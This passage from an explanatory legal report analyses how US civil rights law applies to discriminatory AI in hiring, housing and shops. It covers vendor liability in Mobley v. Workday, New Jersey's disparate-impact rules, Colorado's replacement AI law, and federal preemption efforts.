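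Suppose Asian Americans make up 40% of applicants for a city's jobs and 60% of the people its model shortlists, and the city changes the model to reduce their share of the shortlist to 45%. Under the lower courts' rule, the Asian American applicants have no equal protection claim. Somin, a law professor, thinks the rule permits many kinds of deliberate discrimination against minorities. If the Supreme Court rejects the rule, those applicants could pursue a claim using evidence of the city's purpose.

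The civil rights group PRRAC (2026) notes that courts could still uphold policies like Montgomery County's after such a ruling, because the justices agreed to decide only one narrow question, but the group worries that the justices will go further. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the decision could also affect how disparate impact works in employment.

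### Setting different thresholds by race

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 clearly bans separate racial cutoffs for employment tests, no matter how strong the evidence is that a test underrates Black applicants.

Private employers had more freedom with other kinds of racial preference. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court let a company reserve half the places on a training programme for Black workers, because almost none of its skilled workers were Black. The Court has not overruled *Weber*, though the Office of Legal Counsel notes that some might think later decisions have fatally undercut it. The Office itself takes the narrower position that employers may use race, at most, to remedy specific instances of past discrimination. Since the EEOC's July repeal, employers can also no longer claim Title VII's good-faith protection by following the 1979 guidelines.

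Outside employment, no specific ban on separate thresholds applies to businesses, but Section 1981 still does. Suppose the clothing shop in the running example sets its face-matching software to flag white visitors at a similarity score of 90 and Black visitors at 95, so that both groups are falsely matched equally often. A white customer wrongly turned away at 92 could show that he would have got in had he been Black, and the shop's settings would prove that it used race on purpose. The shop could reply that it only wanted to equalise errors, but it would be unwise to rely on good motives after *Students for Fair Admissions*.

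The shop could instead raise the threshold to 95 for everyone, though it would then miss more real troublemakers. Or the vendor could retrain the software on more photographs of Black faces. The vendor would be considering race when choosing the training data, but letting one visitor into a shop does not keep another out, whereas university places are limited. If the error rate falls for Black visitors and stays the same for white visitors, it is hard to see who would have a reason to sue.

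## Who is liable, the AI vendor or the organisation that uses it?

The organisation that uses the AI is nearly always easier to hold liable, but sometimes the vendor is liable too. An employer owes job applicants the same duties whether software or staff reject them. Whether the vendor also owes them duties depends on the statute. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal judge in California accepted that a vendor of hiring software can be sued under the employment statutes. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated.

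### The user's own duty

The Supreme Court remarked in a footnote to *Manhart*, the pension case, that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities "by delegating discriminatory programs to corporate shells". ADA Title III similarly forbids businesses to discriminate through contracts with others. Since October 2026, Connecticut has explicitly barred employers from defending a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

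A vendor's secrecy does not help the user either. An employer that has to justify a screening tool under Title VII will struggle if it cannot find out what the tool measures. Its contract may oblige the vendor to reimburse any damages, but that only moves money between the two companies. (Colorado has its own rules on how they share fault.)

An organisation that uses discriminatory AI is safer from liability under a statute that requires intent. In *General Building Contractors Association v. Pennsylvania* (1982), construction firms had hired through a union that discriminated against Black workers. The Supreme Court held that Section 1981 prohibited only the firms' own intentional discrimination, and that they were not liable for the union's discrimination because the union was not their agent. A shop that bought face-matching software without knowing that the vendor had rigged it against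 Black customers could make the same argument.

### Mobley's hundred applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and every employer turned him down. One job allegedly had the same requirements as the work he was already doing as a contractor for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

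In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. A rejection by one employer would have proved little, and he could not see which employers had switched on Workday's AI features. But because he sued only the vendor, his case depended on whether federal employment law applied to Workday.

### The July 2024 ruling

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him file another. Her ruling on the second, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, which Title VII defines as a business that regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer". Mobley had found the advertisements himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday only when he applied, so Workday was screening applicants rather than finding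 them.

Lin also dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, including the one under Section 1981. Mobley argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but knowing about them is not the same as intending them. He may ask to restore these claims if he finds evidence of a discriminatory purpose in Workday's records.

Mobley's disparate impact claims survived the motion to dismiss. Judge Lin compared his record to that of a hundred qualified applicants with his traits who had all been rejected by one employer. The comparison was generous, because Mobley's applications shared one CV, and some other weakness in it could explain every rejection. But at this stage he only had to make his claim plausible. He had also alleged that Workday trained its tools on biased data, and the rejections he received early in the morning suggested that no person had read his applications.

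### Scoring candidates and storing their data

Those claims could continue because Lin accepted another theory, that Workday was the employers' agent. Title VII, the age discrimination statute and the ADA all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin read this to mean that a company is an agent, and is itself liable, when an employer gives it a traditional employer's function such as rejecting applicants. Other federal appeals courts had already applied this idea to people. In *Spirt* (1982), a benefits administrator used mortality tables that gave men higher pensions than women, and the court held it liable because the employer had put it in charge of benefits. Lin found nothing in the statutes to suggest a different result when software does the work.

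Most software companies would still not be agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the employer alone has chosen the rule. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, and neither would the provider of the email service that delivers the rejections. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly helped choose which applicants went forward.

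In *Algorithm as Agent*, a September 2026 essay in the Stanford Law Review, Chang does not treat a vendor as an employer's agent if its software, like a spreadsheet, stores candidates' details without scoring them. Software that makes recommendations to a recruiter is a harder case. Chang would treat its vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendations, for example by never interviewing anyone below a certain score. This test is realistic about how people use such tools, but it makes a vendor's legal status depend on its customers' habits, so the same product could make its vendor an agent of one employer and not of another.

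Workday objected that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that employees cannot sue their supervisors personally under Title VII. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this point too late, but she also disagreed with it. She reasoned that *Miller* protected individuals with limited resources, whose employers had strong reasons to control their conduct, whereas Workday is a large company whose customers allegedly did not closely control its tools.

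She tested Workday's position with an invented case in which a vendor sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor knows this, but the employers do not. Workday's lawyer conceded that the employers would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. So unless the vendor is liable as an agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Applicants could still bring a disparate impact claim against the employers, but they could not get damages for distress.

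### Control and the end of *Chevron*

Title VII does not define "agent". Chang cites *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that an undefined term normally keeps its settled meaning, if it has one, in the common law, the law built up through judges' decisions. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the common law, describes an agent as someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control.

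Control is difficult to establish because an employer usually cannot see how a vendor's model ranks people. Lin had used the customers' lack of tight control as a reason not to apply *Miller*. Chang answers that the common law requires only a right of control, even if nobody exercises it, and that a client need not direct an agent's professional judgement. Workday's customers can switch features off, reconfigure them, audit their results, overrule them or end the contract.

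This reconciles the two points, since someone can control a company enough to make it an agent without supervising it like an employee. But a spreadsheet's buyer can also change its settings, overrule its results and cancel the subscription. Control therefore barely distinguishes Workday from a spreadsheet company, and the argument depends on what the software does. An appeals court that applied the control requirement more strictly could reject the argument.

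Another possible objection is based on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the June 2024 decision that overruled *Chevron* (1984) and ended courts' deference to agencies. The EEOC (2024) had supported Mobley in a brief that April. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the commission cited guidance it later deleted. If the agent theory had rested on the EEOC's authority, it would now be hard to defend.

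Chang replies that Lin's ruling never depended on deference to a government agency. It came two weeks after *Loper Bright* and relied on the statutes' words and earlier court decisions. Chang adds that *Loper Bright* requires judges to find a statute's best meaning for themselves, which leads them back to the common law. This convincingly answers the objection about deference, but it does not establish that Lin's reading is the best one. No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether an AI vendor can be an employer's agent.

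### The collective on age claims

The age discrimination statute lets people with similar claims sue together in a collective action, which each person must opt to join. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed one so that potential members could be notified. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. The result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. The order excludes applicants who failed only a rule the employer had chosen, in line with the spreadsheet example.

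Workday said the collective had no members because its software does not recommend anyone. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with a job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought an applicant with a "low" match could count as someone the software had not recommended, and she told the parties to work out which applicants should count. Two months later she added Spotlight and Fetch, features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024.

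Reports of the case often cite a figure of 1.1 billion applications. Chang describes these as applications that Workday processed, but Lin quotes a line from Workday's brief that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday". The figure is not the size of the collective. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits in the collective's definition, and one person may have sent many applications.

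Workday then argued that the age statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. It said that Congress had considered protecting applicants but had not done so, and that an earlier California decision in their favour had depended on *Chevron* deference to agencies. Lin rejected both arguments on 6 March 2026. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that *Loper Bright* freed courts from having to follow agencies but did not forbid them to agree. The campaign group AARP has pointed out that the statute protects "any individual", according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately, so the Ninth Circuit may not consider the question for years.

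### California's direct liability for agents

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act also defines an employer to include an employer's agent. The Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court whether a company that carried out medical screening for employers could itself be liable under the Act. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), Jenkins answered for the court that it could, if it had at least five employees and acted for an employer in activities that the Act regulates. The court did not decide whether the employer's control over the agent matters (California Supreme Court, *Supreme Court Minutes*, 2023).

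California rules from October 2025 apply the same idea to AI. The definition Chang quotes treats as an agent anyone who carries out one of an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, even if software does some or all of the work. Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers all accept the theory, which Chang treats as strong evidence that it is sound. But the lawyers' agreement adds nothing, since they are paid to argue for the theory, and a state's rules cannot settle what Congress meant by "agent". *Raines* is better support because the state and federal definitions are so similar, though it does not bind federal courts on federal law.

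Mobley and three other plaintiffs have added claims under the California Act. Lin dismissed these in March 2026 because the complaint did not connect the applicants to California. The plaintiffs rewrote it, and on 22 June she ruled that the claims could continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that it was enough for the plaintiffs to allege that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. An applicant in another state can therefore use California law against Workday, at least for now. Law360 reports that, at a hearing before the ruling, Lin called Workday's contrary position "odd" because it would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states.

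She also relied on *Raines* to hold that Workday is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. This makes the claim much easier to bring than Mobley's earlier one under the same Act, in which he accused Workday of helping its customers to discriminate. For that earlier claim, he had to name employers that had discriminated and show that Workday knew.

The June ruling revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and survived cancer. Lin had dismissed it in March because the complaint did not suggest how software could detect either condition. Hughes now alleges that the software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. Lin did not allow two late additions: a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff, and an argument that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

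### Workday's attempt to break up the case

By September 2026 the plaintiffs had asked Judge Lin to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

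Workday says there is no evidence that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of those people. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides whether to turn on the three disputed features. Two different companies built those features and trained them on different data. Recruiters make the final decisions. Workday therefore argues that a court could decide only job by job whether the company had acted as an agent. Workday is exploiting a weakness in the agency test, whose result depends on how each employer uses the tool.

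Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused any disparity. If that is right, the gap is serious, because a disparate impact claim fails without proof of causation. Workday also notes that the plaintiffs met with rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker, because most job applications end that way. It would be more useful to compare older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, at employers with the feature on and at employers with it off.

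Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she dissolves the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few would pay for a statistical study of Workday's software to pursue a claim over one lost job. The ruling would not necessarily affect the agent theory, which individual plaintiffs could still use.

### Vendors under the other statutes

Lin's reasoning depends on the words "any agent". Title II, Title VI and Section 1981 do not use those words to describe who is liable, but their absence does not always help the vendor.

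Title II gives customers a right to equal enjoyment and forbids any "person" from denying it. A customer could argue that "person" includes the face-matching vendor in the running example if the vendor maintains the watchlist and tells the restaurant's guard whom to exclude. She could not argue this if the restaurant compiled the list and chose the settings. In most courts she would also have to prove intent, and the most she could win is an injunction. An injunction could still be valuable because the vendor can correct the software for every restaurant that uses it.

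Title VI forbids discrimination under a "program or activity" that receives federal money. A vendor that has accepted none can argue that it never agreed to Title VI's duties, unless a court treats it as a recipient because it has taken over so much of a hospital's work. The hospital may also have a defence. In *Gebser v. Lago Vista* (1998), under a similar statute on sex discrimination in education, the Supreme Court refused to make a school district pay damages for a teacher's misconduct because no official with the power to stop it had known about it. A hospital could try the same argument if its vendor had secretly built racial discrimination into a product.

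Section 1981 protects the right to make contracts and does not specify whose interference it prohibits. A vendor that deliberately blocked Black customers could therefore be liable without being anyone's agent. Mobley's claim under this statute failed for lack of intent, not because Workday was a vendor. The Fair Housing Act is also written broadly, and the judge in the SafeRent case let tenants sue the company that supplied their scores. ADA Title III is narrower because it applies to whoever owns, leases or operates the business premises. That would cover a vendor that ran an unstaffed shop but probably not one that only sold the shop its camera. The Constitution binds a vendor only if the vendor is a state actor.

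### Developers of general-purpose models

Workday sells software for hiring, whereas the developer of a general-purpose language model often does not know whether its customers are using the model to rank tenants, take restaurant bookings or write poems.

Suppose a landlord pays for online access to such a model and tells it to rank applicants by how good a tenant each would be, and it ranks Black applicants lower. The landlord has to justify the ranking under the Fair Housing Act, even though he did not choose the criteria. The model supplied the criteria instead of applying the user's, as a spreadsheet does, and on Lin's reasoning that would count as taking part in the decision. The developer can still compare itself to the spreadsheet company, because it provided a general-purpose tool and never agreed to select tenants for landlords. Terms of use that forbid automated tenant screening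 would help it show that it made no such agreement. If a third company had built a tenant-screening product on the model and sold it to landlords, that company would most closely resemble Workday.

An expert could help show who caused the disparity by giving the model the same applications with different instructions. If Black applicants still rank lower when the instructions are neutral, the developer's model is probably the cause. If the disparity appears only when the landlord asks for people from "stable neighbourhoods", or after he has trained the model further on his own past decisions, he is responsible for it.

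Chang cites *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about someone. The journalist had chosen the question and realised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false, so in Chang's view the user was still making the decision. But *Walters* was a defamation case, and it helps a developer least when nobody checks the model's answers, as when a landlord reads only the model's top ten applications out of a thousand and leaves the other 990 decisions to the model.

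Developers have the strongest defence when they publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download. Chang argues that an employer who runs such a model itself has delegated nothing to the developer, so no agency relationship exists. The developer also cannot see how the employer uses the model or correct the employer's copy.

A restaurant might adapt either kind of model to handle bookings, and the resulting assistant might turn away people with Arabic names. Title II applies to the restaurant, and a court could order it to stop using the assistant. The developer did not operate the restaurant or know about the bookings, so it would be hard to argue that the developer was the "person" who denied a customer a table. The customer's case against the developer would be stronger if it had received test results showing that the model reacted to Arabic names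 and had kept selling the model to restaurants as a booking assistant. She could then argue that the developer knowingly sold a product that treats people differently because of their origin, but it is unsettled whether that amounts to intentional discrimination, even for an employer that uses such a model.

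## What do state laws add?

Federal civil rights law sets a minimum, and states are mostly free to forbid more. In the running example, the visitor would gain most from a state law that covers ordinary shops and does not require proof of intent, such as New Jersey's. Several other states have passed laws specifically about AI, but most cover only certain kinds of decision, and some let only the state attorney general enforce them.

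### New Jersey's rules on disparate impact

New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination (LAD) covers employers, landlords, lenders and businesses open to the public. The state's supreme court said in 1993 that "it is at the effects of discrimination that the LAD is aimed", as quoted in the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025). The division adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025) says the rules largely restate existing state law, so repealing them would not necessarily end liability for unintended effects.

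The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) forbid a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group unless it is necessary for a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest" that a less discriminatory alternative would not serve. An interest is substantial if it is core to the organisation and directly related to what it does. The harm can be actual or predictable, so someone can challenge a camera system that a business has announced but not yet switched on, though not one that its managers are still discussing.

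In most cases the three steps and the burdens of proof resemble those under Title VII. Each side needs empirical evidence, which anecdotes can support but not replace. In housing and home loan cases, however, the landlord or lender has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas under HUD's rule the tenant has to prove that one does. A landlord can try to meet this burden by explaining which options it considered and why it chose the one it did.

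The rules give examples of how hiring software can disadvantage some applicants. A tool trained on data about a computer company's mostly white, male staff might mark a woman down because her CV lists "women's field hockey" rather than football. A tool that analyses faces in video interviews may score people with darker skin or disabilities lower if its developer tested it mainly on white people without disabilities. The rules also adopt the 1978 Uniform Guidelines and extend them to every trait that the state law protects. The four-fifths guideline should therefore still apply in New Jersey even if every federal agency abandons it.

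Under the rules, landlords may not be able to justify automatically refusing everyone below a minimum credit score. If a landlord's income requirement has a disparate impact on voucher holders, the landlord can justify it only by applying it to the tenant's own share of the rent. Both provisions could have helped Mary Louis, whose SafeRent score ignored her voucher.

### The restaurant and the shop in New Jersey

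New Jersey's statute lists restaurants, retail shops and hospitals as places of public accommodation, so it covers the clothing shop, which Title II does not. The agency's guidance gives a very similar example, in which a store uses face recognition to ban former shoplifters and wrongly flags people in religious headwear more often than other customers.

A Black visitor to either business would first have to prove the difference in error rates. One restaurant's records might not be enough. At the earlier rates of 40 false matches per 10,000 Black visitors and 10 per 10,000 white visitors, a restaurant that had scanned 500 people of each race would expect two false matches among Black visitors and perhaps one or none among white visitors. She would need the vendor's test results or figures from many branches. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the agency reads the law as letting non-profit organisations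 bring complaints too, so an advocacy group could gather this evidence.

The business would then have to justify the system. A restaurant can plausibly call protecting its diners a core interest, as a shop can with preventing theft. But the business must also show that the software serves that interest effectively, which is hard if nobody has counted how many real troublemakers it catches. If the business succeeds, the visitor can propose having a guard compare the photographs as an alternative, but she would need the kind of evidence that was missing in *Hardie*.

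Under state law, the visitor would not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, and the shop's customer would not have to identify a purchase that the guard prevented. It also allows damages for distress, which Title II does not. If the problem arises from the visitor's disability or religious headwear, she can ask for a reasonable accommodation, such as a manual check.

Neither business could blame the vendor. If a business's practice has a disparate impact and depends on an outside product, the business must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the product complies with the law. The rules do not list those steps, but asking the vendor for error rates by race is an obvious one.

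### Police, jails and schools

New Jersey's rules also cover public bodies, including police forces, jails and many schools. Unlike the Equal Protection Clause, they do not require proof of intent, so a police force may have to justify where it patrols if that choice disproportionately affects one racial group.

The agency's guidance describes how software can make such a choice worse. Researchers ran PredPol, a policing program that has since been discontinued, on simulated drug crimes. It picked out neighbourhoods that already appeared too often in police records. The researchers assumed that officers sent there would observe more crime, and when they fed those observations back into the program, it predicted still more crime in the same places. In New Jersey, residents could challenge this result without having to prove that the city intended it, which would be difficult.

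The rules cover police forces and jails under the heading of public accommodations, so a visitor to a city building could argue that the same test applies at its entrance, which the rules do not mention.

### The mortgage lenders' lawsuit

On 3 September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents more than 2,000 companies, asked a federal court in New Jersey to strike the rules down. The Pacific Legal Foundation, its pro bono counsel, argues that the rules push businesses to sort customers by race and that they ignore the limits the Supreme Court set in *Inclusive Communities*. The foundation also objects that a lender cannot prove that no better alternative exists.

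The foundation exaggerates when it says that any statistical gap can lead to liability, because a lender can still justify its practice. Criticism of the burden of proof is stronger, since a lender cannot test every possible model. The rules ease this burden by letting the lender point to the options it considered, but they do not specify how many are enough.

*Inclusive Communities* interpreted the federal housing statute, and a state may normally give tenants and borrowers more protection than that statute. The association must therefore show that New Jersey's rules conflict with federal law or the Constitution. The suit could become an early test of whether the constitutional objections to disparate impact also apply to states. A ruling limited to housing and home loans would not change the law for the restaurant or the shop.

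### States with no general law on public accommodations

Alabama, Georgia, Mississippi, North Carolina and Texas appear to have no meaningful general public accommodations law, judging by Brody and Bickford's 2020 survey, updated for Virginia's newer law. All five have rules on access for disabled people, and some cities have their own ordinances. But if a clothing shop in rural Georgia wrongly excludes a Black customer because of an AI camera's error, she can probably sue only under Section 1981, which requires her to prove intent. In California she could also use the Unruh Act, which usually requires intent too, and in the District of Columbia she could base a claim on unintended effects.

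### Colorado repeals its duty of care

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on discrimination by AI. Vendors and users of "high-risk" systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful effects that nobody intended. Users would also have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

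None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, and xAI challenged the act in federal court. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's suit could delay it.

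The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates how organisations tell people about automated decisions and respond to their objections, but it contains no duty to prevent discrimination. It covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies only if the software materially influenced the decision, meaning that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. The law excludes advertising, so it would not help plaintiffs in a Colorado case like the one against Meta. It also excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, much as Judge Lin distinguished spreadsheets from Workday's software.

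### What a rejected applicant can ask for

The Black applicant whom the warehouse rejected after a false match has no federal right to an explanation. In Colorado, the warehouse must tell applicants that it uses face-matching software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. She can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

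She can also ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to overrule the software, and must look at the available primary evidence rather than simply defer to the output. For a false match, that should mean comparing the photographs. But the warehouse only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a large employer with thousands of applicants will probably argue about what that requires.

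The applicant cannot sue if the warehouse ignores these duties. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 must usually give a business 60 days to correct a violation first.

The law adds little for the four places in the running example. Restaurants and clothing shops are not on its list, though Colorado's older Anti-Discrimination Act still covers them. Most hospitals are exempt from the notice and review duties except when they are acting as employers. It is less clear whether the law covers the city. The list includes public benefits, but the duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", and a city benefits office may not count as doing business. However, the law's special provisions for school districts' complaint procedures suggest that the legislature expected it to apply to public bodies.

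### Sharing the blame in Colorado

The liability section of Colorado's SB 26-189 matters most for discrimination claims. It makes both vendors and users potentially liable under the state's existing discrimination laws for a decision that the software materially influenced, and it divides responsibility between them by relative fault. A claimant may therefore be able to hold a vendor like Workday liable without first proving that it was the employer's agent, but she still has to prove discrimination under the existing laws.

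Suppose she wins $100,000, and the court finds the vendor 70% at fault for a badly tested model and the employer 30% at fault for ignoring complaints. The vendor owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The new law does not itself make either company responsible for the other's share, so if the vendor is bankrupt, she may recover only $30,000 unless another rule of state law lets her collect more.

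A vendor is liable only if the customer used the product in a way that the vendor intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. The developer of a general-purpose language model would therefore have a good defence if a landlord broke the developer's terms by using the model to rank tenants. The landlord would still be liable for his own conduct.

The law also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory acts to another company. Neither a vendor nor an employer can now require the other to pay for its share of the fault, though both can still buy insurance. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of this provision.

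### Was the change an improvement?

Businesses had complained that the 2024 act's risk programmes and impact assessments were too broad, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. A small landlord who buys a screening product can't easily assess it, and an assessment that nobody outside the company reads may achieve little. The replacement gives individuals something they can use, and it had support from both parties, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports. The first act had protected nobody in two years, and the replacement was meant to take effect.

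The new approach relies on individuals to discover a pattern they cannot see. The warehouse applicant may learn that the software rejected her, but not that it wrongly flags Black applicants four times as often as white ones. The 2024 act would have required someone to look for that difference before anyone lost a job. Human review also corrects mistakes only for people who ask for it, and the model can keep making the same mistake about everyone else.

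Individuals could not sue under Colorado's old act either, which limits what the state lost by repealing it. The new law is probably more useful to one person with a false match, but the old act was better for a group that a model consistently underrates, provided that the attorney general had the staff to enforce it.

### Illinois, Texas and Connecticut

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal if that use "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" based on a protected trait. They must also give notice that they are using AI for these purposes. The amendment also forbids them to use ZIP codes "as a proxy" for a protected trait. It is unclear whether this would stop a shop from using ZIP codes only to estimate commuting time. The Act covers public employers and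 very small ones, but the amendment does not protect customers.

Texas took nearly the opposite approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on the same day. The Act bans developing or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Government agencies face some additional rules, including a ban on scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified harm. The Act does not change Texas's employment statute, so workers there can still bring disparate impact claims. But it gives almost no new protection to a customer whom a Dallas clothing shop turns away after an unintended false match.

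Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 in late May 2026. The law bars using automated tools as a defence, and this provision takes effect on 1 October, according to lawsnap's *Connecticut Just Barred the “Algorithm Did It” Defense*. The provision mostly confirms what courts would have decided anyway. It probably does not stop an employer from arguing that the tool measures something the job requires.

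Another provision, on anti-bias testing, may have more effect. A court or agency hearing a complaint must consider any evidence of such testing, "or lack of evidence", including how recent the tests were and how the employer responded to them, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions*. An employer that never tested its software would have to explain why, and one that found a problem and ignored it could be worse off. Employers must start telling workers and applicants about these tools in October 2027. Ogletree Deakins notes that only the attorney general can enforce that duty. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out that the law does not require employers to assess risks in advance.

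| State law | What it covers | Are unintended effects enough? | Who can enforce it | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's rules | Jobs, housing, loans, contracts, businesses open to the public | Yes, unless justified | Injured people, state officials, some organisations | Covered, including police and jails |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Seven kinds of important decision | Depends on older state law | Attorney general for notice and review; injured people under older law | Probably covered for benefits and schools |
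| Illinois amendment | Jobs | Yes | Workers and state officials | Covered as employers |
| Texas AI act | AI systems generally | No | Attorney general | Some additional rules |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Jobs, for the provisions on discrimination | Yes, under the state's employment law | Workers for discrimination; attorney general for notices | Covered as employers |

### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

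Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by passing a statute that conflicts with them or expressly replaces them, but it has not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results. That could be true of a model whose accurate predictions differ by race, but a face-matching system that confuses two people is already giving a false result. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's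 AI Landscape* counts this one among the pressures surrounding Colorado's rewrite of its act. Trump's earlier order on disparate impact also told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the suspension as applying to laws on AI development. If that is right, Colorado's requirement that vendors document their products might be at risk,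 but Illinois's rule on how employers use AI would be much safer. New Jersey's law would be safer still, because it applies to any discriminatory practice, whether or not it involves software.

A Senate draft reported in September would go further on safety. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Its effect on discrimination claims would depend on whether the final wording left general civil rights statutes in force. Neither draft appears to have become law. Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects differences between the states to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

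### The AI Civil Rights Act

Some Democrats want federal law to do more. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act in December 2025, a few days before Trump signed his order. The bill would forbid vendors and users to offer or use an algorithm that causes an unjustified disparate impact in important decisions, including those about jobs, housing, credit and public accommodations. Independent auditors would have to evaluate systems before and after release, and injured people could sue.

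The bill would for the first time give the clothing shop's customer a federal claim over unintended effects, which she could also bring against the vendor. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.
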